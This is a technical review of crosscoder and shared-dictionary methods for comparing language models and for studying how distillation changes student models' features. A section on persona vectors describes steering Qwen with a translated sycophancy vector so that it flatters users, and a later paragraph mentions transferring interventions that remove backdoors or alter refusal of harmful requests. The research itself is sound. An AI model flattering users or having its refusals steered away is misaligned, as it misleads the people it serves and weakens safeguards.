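A feature may have long decoder vectors in two networks without meaning the same thing in both. Good reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because a standard crosscoder computes one strength for each feature on each token, using all the networks together. The student and the teacher therefore have no separate strengths to compare.

A dictionary can reconstruct both networks well without aligning them. If a researcher trains one SAE on the student and another on the teacher, then combines them into a single dictionary, it reconstructs both networks as well as the separate SAEs did, but each feature reconstructs only one network. Checking the decoder norms would reveal this, but would not reveal when a feature's activation strength comes entirely from the teacher.

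### Stronger tests

A researcher can learn more by encoding each network separately. Joint encoding adds up the contributions of all the networks, while solo encoding uses the contribution of network $m$ alone:

$$f^m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}^m\, a^m + b_{enc}\big)$$

Each network then has its own list of strengths for the same token. Most of the tests below use these separate lists, though the intervention test needs only the decoder vectors.

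| Test | What a pass requires |
|---|---|
| Solo encoding | The dictionary still rebuilds a network when it reads only that network |
| Cross-reconstruction | Features computed from network A alone rebuild network B |
| Agreement | Solo encodings of the same token pick the same features, with correlated strengths |
| Descriptions | A description written from A's examples also predicts when the feature fires in B |
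| Interventions | Adding the feature's direction changes the output of both networks in the same way |

The stacked SAEs would pass the solo test because each half takes input only from its own network, but they would fail cross-reconstruction because the features that the student activates have no decoder vectors for the teacher.

A standard crosscoder can also fail the solo test simply because its bias is suited to the combined contributions of both networks. If each network contributes 0.6 to a feature and the bias subtracts 0.8, joint encoding gives a strength of 0.4. Solo encoding gives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which the ReLU sets to zero, even though either network alone carries the information. Doubling the remaining contribution would restore the 0.4. A fair solo test of a standard crosscoder therefore requires either recalibrating the encoder first or training it to work with one network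 alone.

### How SharedSAE trains for solo use

Ognev and colleagues took the second route with SharedSAE, the dictionary for four small language models that they published in September 2026. It has 32,768 features, with 128 active on each token. Unlike a crosscoder, it keeps a separate list of strengths $a_m$ for each model. The models share only the choice of which features are active:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\right)$$

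The researchers call each model's term in this sum its vote. Dividing by the length keeps the model with the largest activations from dominating the sum. On half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model determines the features for all four, which prepares each encoder to be used alone.

The loss penalises errors in rebuilding each model from its own strengths. It also has a cross-reconstruction term, which penalises the error when one model's strengths are rescaled to the overall size of another's and passed through that second model's decoder. Training on 3.9 million aligned text positions took about four hours on one graphics processor.

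Removing either the cross-reconstruction loss or the random single-model selection caused large failures that the usual reconstruction score barely reflected. In an earlier version trained on less data, the full dictionary explained 94.5% as much variance as separate SAEs. Without the cross-reconstruction loss, it explained 94.3% as much, but the FVE for rebuilding one model from another's strengths fell from 0.602 to 0.042. Without the random single-model selection, it explained 93.0% as much, but Gemma's solo FVE fell from 0.727 to 0.155.

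### Reconstruction from one model

The main comparison includes two earlier designs for image and multimodal networks, which Ognev and colleagues adapted to language models. USAE (Thasarathan et al., 2025) encodes each batch with one randomly chosen model's encoder, and each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's activations from the result. SPARC (Nasiri-Sarvi et al., 2026) gives each model an encoder and a decoder, rescales every input to length 1, and selects features by the unnormalised sum of their strengths across models. It also trains on cross-reconstruction.

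The FVE scores on held-out text were:

| Model | Width | Layers | Separate SAEs | SharedSAE, joint | SharedSAE, solo | USAE | SPARC, joint | SPARC, solo | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2048 | 28 | 0.838 | 0.798 | 0.804 | 0.760 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2048 | 16 | 0.807 | 0.785 | 0.794 | 0.743 | 0.765 | 0.728 | 0.690 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2048 | 16 | 0.812 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.693 |
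| Gemma-3-1B | 1152 | 26 | 0.868 | 0.825 | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.631 | 0.251 | 0.233 |
| Mean | | | 0.831 | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.574 |

SharedSAE loses little by sharing its features. On three of the four models, it does slightly better when it selects features for that model alone than when it selects them jointly. This makes sense because separate selection can use the features that best suit each model. SPARC does much worse without the other models, especially on Gemma.

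The researchers also replaced each model's activations with the reconstruction and let the model finish its prediction. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means the reconstruction did no better than the average activation and 1 means it did not worsen next-token prediction. SharedSAE averaged 0.957 solo, compared with 0.963 for the separate SAEs.

### Why the crosscoder baseline did so badly

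Gemma accounts for nearly two thirds of the crosscoder's deficit against SharedSAE. The crosscoder, which most research on model comparison uses, has a mean score of 0.574 across all four models and 0.687 on the three models other than Gemma. Its next-token prediction scores on those three average 0.933, close to SharedSAE's 0.954.

Ognev and colleagues wrote the crosscoder baseline themselves from published descriptions and say they checked it against published numbers. It had the same dictionary size, number of active features and training text as the other systems. Their appendices give detailed recipes for USAE and SPARC but not for the crosscoder, so it isn't clear how they scaled its inputs. They say the crosscoder has no separate joint and solo scores, but they don't explain which models' activations it read during evaluation. We therefore can't treat its 0.574 as a solo score and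 compare it with SharedSAE's 0.803.

They don't explain the failure on Gemma either. Raw scale doesn't account for it, because Gemma's raw activations are the largest and a crosscoder that favoured large activations should have rebuilt Gemma best. Calibrating the inputs to equal size leaves Gemma with the smallest vote, and SPARC, which also equalises its inputs, fails on Gemma when the active latents are selected from Gemma alone. But a small vote can't be the whole explanation, because in the earlier version of SharedSAE, calibrating inputs without normalising votes lowered average reconstruction by less than one percentage point.

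Gemma doesn't seem hard to align either. SharedSAE can rebuild Gemma from Qwen3's strengths with an FVE of 0.782, although it also uses some information from Gemma itself. I suspect the problem is the baseline's training or evaluation, not the basic idea of a crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken reached 0.817 with an ordinary crosscoder, but in a different setting, with two larger models, 200 active features and far more text.

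### Do the models agree when they encode separately?

The average FVE for rebuilding one SharedSAE model from another's feature strengths was 0.749, but this test used information from the target model. The active features depended on all four models, including the target, and the rescaling used the size of the target's own strengths on each token. In a stricter test, the active features depended only on the source model, and the researchers fixed one scale for each pair of models in advance. When they inserted the result into the target model, it scored 0.94 on average for next-token prediction, against 0.95 to 0.97 for the target's own features. The translation keeps most of the information the target uses for prediction, although the target's predictions moved about twice as far from the original ones as they did with its own features.

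Agreement between the models also depends heavily on who chooses the features:

| Median agreement between two models | SharedSAE | SPARC | USAE | Separate SAEs, matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of strengths, joint choice | 0.90 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Correlation of strengths, solo choice | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| A feature's 50 strongest positions in common, solo choice | 31.5 | 0 | 28 | 13.5 |

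SPARC has the better alignment when features are selected jointly for all the models, but its median correlation drops to zero when they are selected separately for each model. Joint selection forces all the models to use the same features on the same tokens, which by itself raises the correlation.

Although SPARC's median agreement is zero, its four models still share 49 of their 128 features on an average token, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. But Gemma uses only about 7,700 of SPARC's features, while OLMo-2 uses about 31,000. The models agree fairly well on roughly 7,600 common features and hardly at all on the many rare ones, which largely determine the median. The comparison also favours SharedSAE, because its agreement scores come from the fully trained version, while SPARC's come from a version trained for 8 epochs and USAE's from one trained for 32.

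Part of SharedSAE's agreement is also a product of its training, which rewards shared choices and cross-reconstruction. Several checks suggest that it isn't only that:

- When the researchers shuffled features among others of similar frequency, chance agreement was about 3 features per token and a correlation of about zero.
- On Wikipedia, which the dictionary hadn't trained on, the median solo correlation was 0.72. That is a little lower than before but still far above the level for separate SAEs.
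- The best map between two models' lists of strengths was the simplest one, from each feature to its namesake. It explained 69 to 74% of the variation, while regressions free to combine any features explained 66 to 70%.

I find the last result the most persuasive because it tests whether feature 812 in one model is the right counterpart for feature 812 in another. Feature directions agree less well. If two features point in similar directions in one model, their counterparts should do so in the other, even if the models have different widths. SharedSAE scored 0.31 on a scale where shuffled features score zero.

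Ognev and colleagues tested unequal width on simulated data by planting 512 concepts in three artificial models with widths of 256, 192 and 128. A single dictionary shared by all three models recovered as many concepts as freely matching separate dictionaries did. It also recovered more than SAEs trained on each model alone, with the largest gain in the narrowest model. Every concept was a direction in activation space, so the simulation couldn't show what happens when a small network represents a concept differently.

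SharedSAE is also poorly suited to finding features exclusive to one model, because its training is designed to make features shared. After the researchers removed the limit on active features, only 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one model. This low count reflects the training method more than how similar the four models are.

### Attaching later models

If the dictionary describes something common to the models, adding a new model should not require changing the dictionary. To test this, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder, a decoder and biases for each new model. They used the features selected jointly from the original models as the reference, and on half the training steps they selected features from the new model alone.

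They first held out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and attached the fourth. The attached models' solo FVE averaged 98% of what their own SAEs achieved. Then they attached models that had played no part in the original training:

| New model | Solo FVE relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, without practice at choosing alone | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, with practice | 97% |
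| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 101% |

The two Qwen3.5 runs showed the same pattern as the earlier ablation. Both reconstructed the model well when the original four models were used to select the features, but only one did so without them. Qwen3.5 is the hardest case because most of its layers use linear attention, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is the easiest because its base model was already in the dictionary.

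The newly added models' strengths correlated with those of the original models about as well as the original models' strengths did with each other (0.78 to 0.79). This is better evidence of alignment than reconstruction alone, because a new decoder with 32,768 directions to learn could probably reconstruct a model's activations fairly well from any rich description of the text.

For distillation, this suggests training a dictionary on the teacher and a few other models, freezing it, and attaching the student before and after its training. Both versions of the student would then be described with the same features, and neither could influence which features the dictionary contains. But the dictionary could lack features that only the student has.

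### Shared descriptions and partly shared functions

The researchers next tested whether a description of a feature holds in every model. They sampled 100 features, had a language model describe each from its strongest examples, and scored the descriptions on new text. Only about 17% of the descriptions based on all four models together passed the clarity threshold in at least one model. Those had an average clarity of 0.85 across all the models, but this average includes the models where they passed, so it overstates how well descriptions transfer.

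A second test compared descriptions written separately from each model's examples. For 88 of 90 features, all four descriptions described the same concept. Of the 90, 51 captured phrases or grammar, 24 particular words, and 15 abstract topics or patterns of discourse. The researchers had picked most of the candidates because many models used them and their strengths agreed, so the result shows that well-aligned features usually mean the same thing across models. This 98% agreement may not hold for the whole dictionary.

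A feature can fire on the same text in two models but affect their outputs differently. To measure this, Ognev and colleagues gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the model's input, and an output score, for how directly it affects the model's output. Across pairs of models, the correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores, so a feature's score in one model accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Even a perfect correlation between output scores would not prove that the effects are the same, since two features can affect the output equally strongly in different ways.

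A more direct experiment added a feature's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose probability scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, where 1 means the lists are identical. Mismatched features scored 0. The 0.19 is a lower bound, because a feature sometimes promoted different words for the same idea in different models. A feature for geological strata, for example, promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3.

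The researchers also steered all four models with 12 of the features. At a moderate strength, judges that didn't know which texts had been steered found the intended concept 16 to 22 percentage points more often, and the texts lost little coherence. Random features had almost no effect. Features for topics such as geology or religion worked in several models, while those that detected particular words, such as the names of months, never did. The features' functions therefore agree only partly across models, so researchers have to test a feature in the student to know what it does there.

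### Carrying a persona from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken used interventions to check their crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They started with three persona vectors, which are directions in Llama's activations that make its answers more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to invented facts. They had found these vectors without a crosscoder, and none closely resembled a feature in the dictionary (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38).

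To translate a vector $v$ into Qwen's space, they took the ten shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions:

$$v^{Qwen} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, W_{dec,i}^{Qwen}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos\big(W_{dec,i}^{Llama},\, v\big)$$

They then scaled the translated sycophancy vector to the length of the original. When they added it to Qwen's activations, Qwen began to flatter the user much as Llama had.

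The experiment shows that at least some shared features have related effects in both models, which a reconstruction score can't show. But the main evidence is a comparison of sample answers, and sycophancy is a broad behaviour that many directions might produce. Repeating the translation with other groups of ten shared features would show how specific the effect is to the original ten. The test also uses only the decoders, so it doesn't establish that the encoder could detect sycophancy from Qwen's activations alone. Both models are 4096 wide, so the test doesn't cover models of different widths.

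A further check would be to find the sycophancy vector directly in Qwen and compare it with the translated one. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) sets up this comparison between small and large models. It fits an affine map from the small model's activations to the large one's, uses the map to transfer steering vectors, and notes that the same procedure can find a vector directly in the large model.

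Steering can transfer between networks without a sparse dictionary. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* used learned maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to transfer interventions that removed backdoors or changed how the models refused harmful requests. Successful transfer is therefore evidence that two networks have related representations, but only weak evidence that the crosscoder has divided those representations into the right features.

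### Simpler maps between networks

The simplest form of model stitching fits one affine map from network A's activations to network B's. In 2025, Alan Chen and colleagues used such maps to transfer features between language models of different sizes. Their method trains a map in each direction and adds a penalty if mapping an activation to the other network and back doesn't return the original. Jiralerspong and Bricken adopted this method for the exclusivity score.

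When the networks differ in width, this penalty can't reach zero in both directions. An activation can go from a 1536-wide student to a 3584-wide teacher and back without loss, but a teacher activation that passes through the student's space loses at least 2048 dimensions. A linear map from the student can also reach at most a 1536-dimensional subspace of the teacher's space, though a sparse code can reach more because the choice of active features is nonlinear. These limits matter only to the extent that the teacher's activations vary outside the best such subspace, and they may not vary much there.

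Stitching every pair in a group of $n$ networks takes $n(n-1)$ maps, or 20 for five networks. Kim and colleagues need only two linear adapters per network, or ten for five networks, because they connect every network to one shared space. All the networks use the same two small nonlinear modules between the adapters and this space. Kim and colleagues can add a new model by training adapters for it, and 10,000 text positions were nearly enough to do so.

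In their space, they could use one model's representation of a held-out text to pick out another model's representation of the same text from 3,600 candidates more than 99% of the time. On texts about nine behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy, they succeeded 61 to 79% of the time. They also trained a single probe per behaviour on four of the models together, and these probes worked almost as well on OLMo-2-7B, which was added later, as on the original four.

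The training loss explicitly pulls matching texts together, and picking one text out of 3,600 takes only about 12 bits of information, so two networks could score well while having little else in common. Kim and colleagues also screened their models in advance with a linear map to Llama-3.2-3B. The models they kept scored at least 90% on a retrieval test, and those they rejected scored at most 5%. The high scores therefore come from networks already known to be alignable, and a researcher with an arbitrary student and teacher should run such a screen first.

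Ognev and colleagues compared their dictionary with linear maps between raw activations. The dictionary reached a mean FVE of 0.726, compared with 0.610 for the maps, and did better on all twelve directed pairs. But the dictionary used information from the target, as described earlier, through the target's vote and the size of its strengths. Replacing the size information with a fixed scale lowered mean FVE by 0.057 in the earlier version, which would be about half of the dictionary's advantage. I wouldn't choose a sparse dictionary just because it might translate activations more accurately.

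The better reason to use a shared dictionary is that it divides the translation into parts. A linear map turns a whole student activation into a whole teacher activation, and if the result is wrong, the error is just another vector. A dictionary can show, for example, that the features for French and for legal language transferred while the one for dates didn't. Researchers can count the features, describe them and test each one. However, SharedSAE's reconstructions miss about a fifth of the variance, including whatever the dictionary failed to learn. The two methods can also be used together. A linear map gives an independent check on a crosscoder, and Kim and colleagues trained an SAE inside their shared space.

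### Similar representations, different reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026) argue in *Convergence Without Understanding* that networks can represent a problem similarly and still reason about it differently. They gave 800 questions to language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and used linear CKA to compare the models' activations at the last token of each question. For each model, they trained probes to predict from a layer's activations whether the model's answer would be correct, and split the layers at the point where the probes first beat chance. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

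If this is right, a dictionary trained on middle layers could show close agreement between a student and teacher that use the information quite differently in later layers. But the size of the drop is doubtful. Another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Wolfram and Schein found no comparable drop in late layers with their nearest-neighbour measure, and SharedSAE translates well between layers about 85% of the way through its models.

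Usama and Chang's causal evidence is also weaker than it first appears. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another model would answer correctly with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe used changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger sample. They conclude that the models share this information without using it. But a model can answer a question without representing whether it will be right. The directions might reflect how hard the question is, in which case we would learn little about how the model reasons from removing them.

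Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on mathematics questions that most of them got right (CKA of 0.89) than on those that most got wrong (0.76). The pattern was reversed in the other three subjects, although the difference was negligible for commonsense questions. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to resemble one another, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The explanation matters for distillation because studies of distilled reasoning usually use mathematics, and a student that improves at it might come to resemble its teacher simply because both now solve the problems.

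Their most useful control was a set of untrained networks, which had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Much of the similarity between networks can therefore come from their common design and from processing the same text. The controls for SharedSAE shuffle its features but don't appear to include untrained networks. A researcher could train the same dictionary on randomly initialised copies of the student and teacher and repeat every test. Any agreement that remained couldn't come from distillation or any other training of the networks.

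## What crosscoders show about distilled students and their teachers

Only Yu and colleagues appear to have trained crosscoders on a student before distillation, the same student afterwards, and a wider teacher. In three of their four experiments, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B made one pass through about 17,000 mathematics problems with on-policy distillation, each time from a different teacher. JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B is the student itself after further reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct answers. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B have the same number of layers as the student but are more than twice as wide. The student's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems started at 41.6%:

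| Teacher | Teacher's width | Student afterwards | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 1536 | 56.6% | 60.5% | 80% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 3584 | 49.4% | 71.1% | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3584 | 43.5% | 62.0% | 9% |

In the fourth experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from a version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with RL, so the networks differ in both width and depth. Every crosscoder reads activations from one middle layer of each network.

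### The swap readout

A crosscoder's shared feature strengths don't show whether the student uses a feature more after training. Neither do the decoder vectors, which are nearly the same for both copies of the student. Yu and colleagues show that feeding in one copy's activation and leaving the other copy's input empty also fails when the two copies are nearly identical, because training determines only the sum of their encoders.

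A made-up example with single numbers shows why. Both copies have an activation of 10 on some token, and their contributions to a feature must total 20. Encoder weights of 1 and 1 give that total, but so do 5 and −3. The first copy's encoder alone gives 10 with the first pair of weights and 50 with the second, and training doesn't favor either pair. Putting the same activation through both encoders and adding the results gives 20 with either pair. An activation of 11 from a later version of the student, processed the same way, gives 22 with either pair.

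In the general case, let $h_B$ and $h_O$ be the student's activations before and after distillation, and $W_B$ and $W_O$ the two encoders. Their joint contribution splits exactly into two terms:

$$W_B h_B + W_O h_O = S\,m + N\,\delta$$

$$S = W_B + W_O,\quad N = \tfrac12(W_B - W_O),\quad m = \tfrac12(h_B + h_O),\quad \delta = h_B - h_O$$

If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's output, the gradients for the two matrices are

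$$\nabla_S = \mathbb{E}[g\,m^\top], \qquad \nabla_N = \mathbb{E}[g\,\delta^\top]$$

Since $\delta$ is only 7 to 12% as long as $m$, training changes $S$ a lot and leaves $N$ close to its random starting values. $N$ starts at about half the size of $S$, and in the trained crosscoders it was still 0.52 to 0.61 times the size of $S$. Reading a student through its own encoder alone gave a result whose random part was at least as large as its meaningful part.

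The swap readout puts the activation $h_s$ of one version of the student through both student encoders and leaves the teacher's activation in place:

$$a_s = S\,h_s + c, \qquad c = W_T h_T + b$$

For two versions $s$ and $s'$ on the same token, the difference is

$$a_{s'} - a_s = S\,(h_{s'} - h_s)$$

$N$ drops out, and the teacher's term cancels. Yu and colleagues prove that no other weighting of the two encoders removes $N$ and still agrees with joint encoding when the two copies are identical. They also rescale each version's activations to the same average length, so that a general increase in activation size doesn't push features over their thresholds. The method can encode activations from versions of the student that the crosscoder never trained on, and it reconstructed one such version's activations as accurately as the original student's.

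The teacher still influences which features fire, because $c$ is part of the total. If a feature fires above 1.0 and the teacher alone contributes 1.2, the feature fires both before and after distillation, even if the student's contribution rises from 0 to 0.3. Counting firings would miss that rise, but measuring the feature's strength would detect it. The swap readout also can't measure how often a wider teacher uses a feature, because a 3584-number activation doesn't fit the student's encoders. That measurement was possible only for the JustRL teacher.

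### Features gained, lost and reweighted

Yu and colleagues counted a feature as gained if it never fired before distillation and fired at least 10 times afterwards, on the same 3 million held-out tokens. The reverse counted as a loss. They found no gains or losses with any of the three teachers.

Nearly half the features in the dictionary fired at least 100 times in the two versions together. Between 98.2% and 99.6% of these kept their firing rate within 20% of its former value. A feature can keep a stable rate, however, while stopping on some tokens and starting on others. Of the features active on a typical token in either version, 12% were active in only one version with the JustRL teacher and 8% with the other teachers.

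The decoder vectors supported the same conclusion. Neither the finished student nor the JustRL teacher dominated any features, while the Skywork teacher dominated 42 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B dominated 30. If the student had acquired either set, its share of those features' decoder norm (the width-corrected model attribution score) should have risen. The average share stayed at 0.19, and no feature's share changed by more than 0.015.

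With the JustRL teacher, the features that changed most included several for words that steer a chain of reasoning:

| Feature fires most strongly on | Student, after distillation | Teacher, relative to the original student |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | −35% | −34% |
| "So", "Therefore" | −35% | −36% |
| "maybe", "perhaps" | +42% | +52% |

Features for such words made up 0.4% of the dictionary but 6 of the 50 most-changed features. The student's and teacher's next-token predictions also differed most at these words, where the KL divergence was about three times the average, so the training signal was strongest there. However, a feature's label can be misleading. A different feature for "So" and "Therefore" fired 34% more often after distillation, so the student wasn't simply using fewer of these words.

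Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation reweights features the student already shares with its teacher. This is well supported when the teacher is JustRL. When the teacher was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the student's next-token predictions changed only a tenth as much, and none of the 50 most-changed features was for a reasoning word. The student had hardly learned anything in that experiment, so it is unsurprising that its features stayed stable.

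### A warm-up on the teacher's answers

Developers often fine-tune a student on a few of the teacher's written answers before on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues tested whether this warm-up helps by adding features. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 704 correct answers from its Qwen3-4B teacher, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Average accuracy was:

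| Student | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.7% | – |
| Warm-up only | 18.9% | 35% |
| Distillation only | 17.6% | 30% |
| Warm-up, then distillation | 22.0% | 46% |
| Teacher | 36.3% | – |

The warm-up added no features that the crosscoder could detect. In a crosscoder trained on the student before and after the warm-up, every feature had a relative decoder norm close to 0.5. The number of features highly specific to the teacher was 24 before the warm-up and 25 after it.

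To compare the warm-up with distillation, the researchers recorded the logarithm of each feature's change in firing rate. With $s$ as the list of changes from the warm-up and $o$ as the list from distillation alone, they fitted

$$s \approx \beta\, o, \qquad \beta = \frac{s^\top o}{o^\top o}$$

The slope was 0.46, so the warm-up moved the features in the same direction as distillation would, but about half as far. For example, a feature for settling on an answer after a long search fired 42% more often after distillation alone, 30% more after the warm-up, and 45% more after both. When the researchers rotated the warm-up's change in a random direction, the slope fell to about zero.

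The warm-up also changed features in ways that distillation didn't. More than half of its effect (56% of the squared length of $s$) lay outside distillation's direction, even excluding one extreme feature for a garbled character. Features for conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation changed most, and much of this change remained after distillation.

The researchers then intervened on the students' activations to test whether these changes improve accuracy. They ran the student before the warm-up, the student after it, and the teacher on the same text. At each token, they took the difference between the two students' feature strengths, decoded it into an activation, and added it to the middle layer of a student that had never had the warm-up. They also subtracted it from a student that had. As a control, they shuffled which feature received which change.

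| Student | Unmodified | Warm-up's change | Shuffled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only (change added) | 18.6% | 21.3% | 15.9% |
| Warm-up, then distillation (change subtracted) | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |

Adding the change closed 2.7 points of the 3.3-point gap between the two students, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The shuffled control had neither effect, so the benefit depends on which features change. These results are the study's strongest causal evidence, and they show that the dictionary captures the useful part of the warm-up's effect.

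The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.5 to 6.0 points, which accounts for the choice of 100 problems but not for variation between training runs. Almost all the gain came from one set of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 37.8% to 45.6%. Accuracy on the other two sets changed by less than a point. The shuffled change was also smaller than the real one (4.5% of the activation's length, compared with 6.2%).

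The intervention also needs the warmed-up student to process every token, so it may pass on the results of computations that the other student can't do. A stricter test would multiply each feature's strength by a constant learned in advance, without running the warmed-up student.

### How far the conclusion reaches

No student in these experiments came close to matching a teacher that had features of its own. The student closed 80% of the gap to JustRL, but JustRL dominated no features, so it had none of its own to pass on. The two 7-billion-parameter teachers did have such features, but the student closed only 26% and 9% of the gap to them. It may have done poorly because it couldn't acquire their features, but it is equally possible that distillation passes on features when it works better than it did here.

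The crosscoders also probably did not find most of what makes the larger teachers better. These teachers started 20 to 30 points ahead of the student, yet the features they dominated included ones for dates and place names. Their advantage may come from better use of shared features, from other layers, or from something the dictionary missed. The crosscoders explained about 81 to 82% of the student's variance but only 77% and 76% of the larger teachers'.

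Even in the student, the crosscoders could have missed new features that are important to its answers, because those features may contribute too little to the reconstruction to be included in the dictionary. Distillation moved the student's activations by 7 to 12% of their length, which is only 0.5 to 1.4% of their squared length. The crosscoders left 18 to 25% of the students' variance unexplained, more than ten times as much. The warm-up intervention eases this concern for one Qwen3 pair, but there is no similar test for the 7-billion-parameter teachers. Researchers could check for missed features with Delta-Crosscoder's extra loss term for the difference between the student's activations before and after distillation.

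Each crosscoder also used one random seed and one layer per network, so it could have missed a feature the student acquired at a later layer. Most of the reasoning text given to the crosscoders came from DeepSeek-R1 rather than from the students' answers, where a newly learned feature might fire most often.

All the students and teachers were based on Qwen models, so the result may not apply to other model families. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compared six preference-tuning methods on Llama, Qwen and SmolLM models and found that the same method could change features differently in different families, which may also be true of distillation.

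### Studies that found new features

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared Qwen models with versions fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features for each of three model sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters). Most features were shared, but some belonged almost entirely to the distilled model, including features for noticing a possible mistake and for checking a result. The distilled model's average decoder share was highest in the 14-billion-parameter pair, which suggests that larger students may develop more features of their own.

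The researchers then removed features that were active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" and had longer decoder vectors in the distilled model. This made the distilled model much less likely to produce those words and hardly affected the base model. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because removing a feature takes more away from the model with the longer vector. Steering gives better evidence that the features matter. Strengthening one feature made the distilled model check its answer to "What is 5-1?" several times, and strengthening another made its reasoning shorter and more direct.

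It is less clear that the features were new. The crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which can split one shared feature into two that look exclusive. Some of the features most specific to the base model also fired in reasoning passages, as we would expect if shared features had been split. Baek and Tegmark think the base model's features merely detect the word "wait", partly because steering with them didn't make the base model correct itself more. But the base model could represent doubt without using that representation to correct itself.

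Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found evidence of this in another distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They ran its reasoning through the original Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the activations from shortly before the reasoning backtracked. Adding the resulting direction to the distilled model made it backtrack more, but adding it to the original model didn't. The direction computed from the distilled model's own activations was similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. Fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing direction to a new behaviour. The direction was also active in many other contexts, so it can only be part of the explanation.

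Shi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RL on the same mathematics problems. The fine-tuning was also a form of distillation, since the training answers came from Qwen3-32B. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B each gained many features with a relative decoder norm above 0.8 and lost some of the base model's features. RL produced few such new features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same difference between the two methods.

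The fine-tuned students improved at mathematics but got worse at some other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 26.0% to 68.4% on one set of mathematics problems and fell from 78.5% to 51.8% on a set of science questions. Losing features could explain the decline, but the researchers didn't restore the features to test this.

They also found that some improvements didn't require new features. They identified 50 features that were stronger in the RL-trained Qwen3 model when it answered questions that the base model got wrong. Amplifying these features in the base model corrected 21 to 38% of its wrong answers on five general tasks. However, the test included only questions the base model had failed, so changing its answers could only help. A random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time, so amplifying 50 random features would be a useful control.

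### Whether the results conflict

Baek and Tegmark studied R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as a finished student, and Yu and colleagues used it as the starting student for further distillation, so the two studies cover successive stages of the same model's training. The model could have gained features for doubt and checking when it trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, then only adjusted them during on-policy distillation.

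The warm-up result looks more like a contradiction, because Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned a student on a teacher's answers and found many new features. But the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Shi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues, warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B, trained with RL |
| Student | Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Training answers | Up to 47,000 | 704, used about twice |
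| Weights trained | All | Small added matrices |
| Crosscoder's sparsity rule | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |

Any of these differences could matter, but the much larger training set and the freedom to change every weight seem the most likely reasons for a real difference in features. The L1 penalty probably added some false differences. It can't easily explain the whole result, because the same kind of crosscoder found few new features after RL. But fine-tuning may have changed the activations more than RL did, in which case the penalty could have split more shared features.

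On-policy distillation and RL both train a model on answers it generates itself, and they had fairly similar results, leaving the model's features largely intact. The JustRL teacher is further evidence of this, since it dominated no features in a BatchTopK crosscoder despite extensive RL.

To settle the disagreement over fine-tuning, a researcher could train a BatchTopK crosscoder on the fine-tuned models of Shi and colleagues. If the new features disappeared, the L1 penalty would be their main cause. If they remained, the researcher could give the Qwen3-1.7B student more training answers in stages and see when new features appear.

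### Students without a crosscoder study

Yu and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have used a crosscoder to compare a teacher with a student trained solely on its text, and their warmed-up student had only 704 training answers. Baek and Tegmark left the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, out of their comparison, and Shi and colleagues left out theirs, Qwen3-32B. A feature found only in one of their finished students could therefore have a counterpart in the teacher, or it could be the student's own way of imitating the teacher. Qwen3-32B would be the easier teacher to add because it shares a tokenizer with the Qwen3 student.

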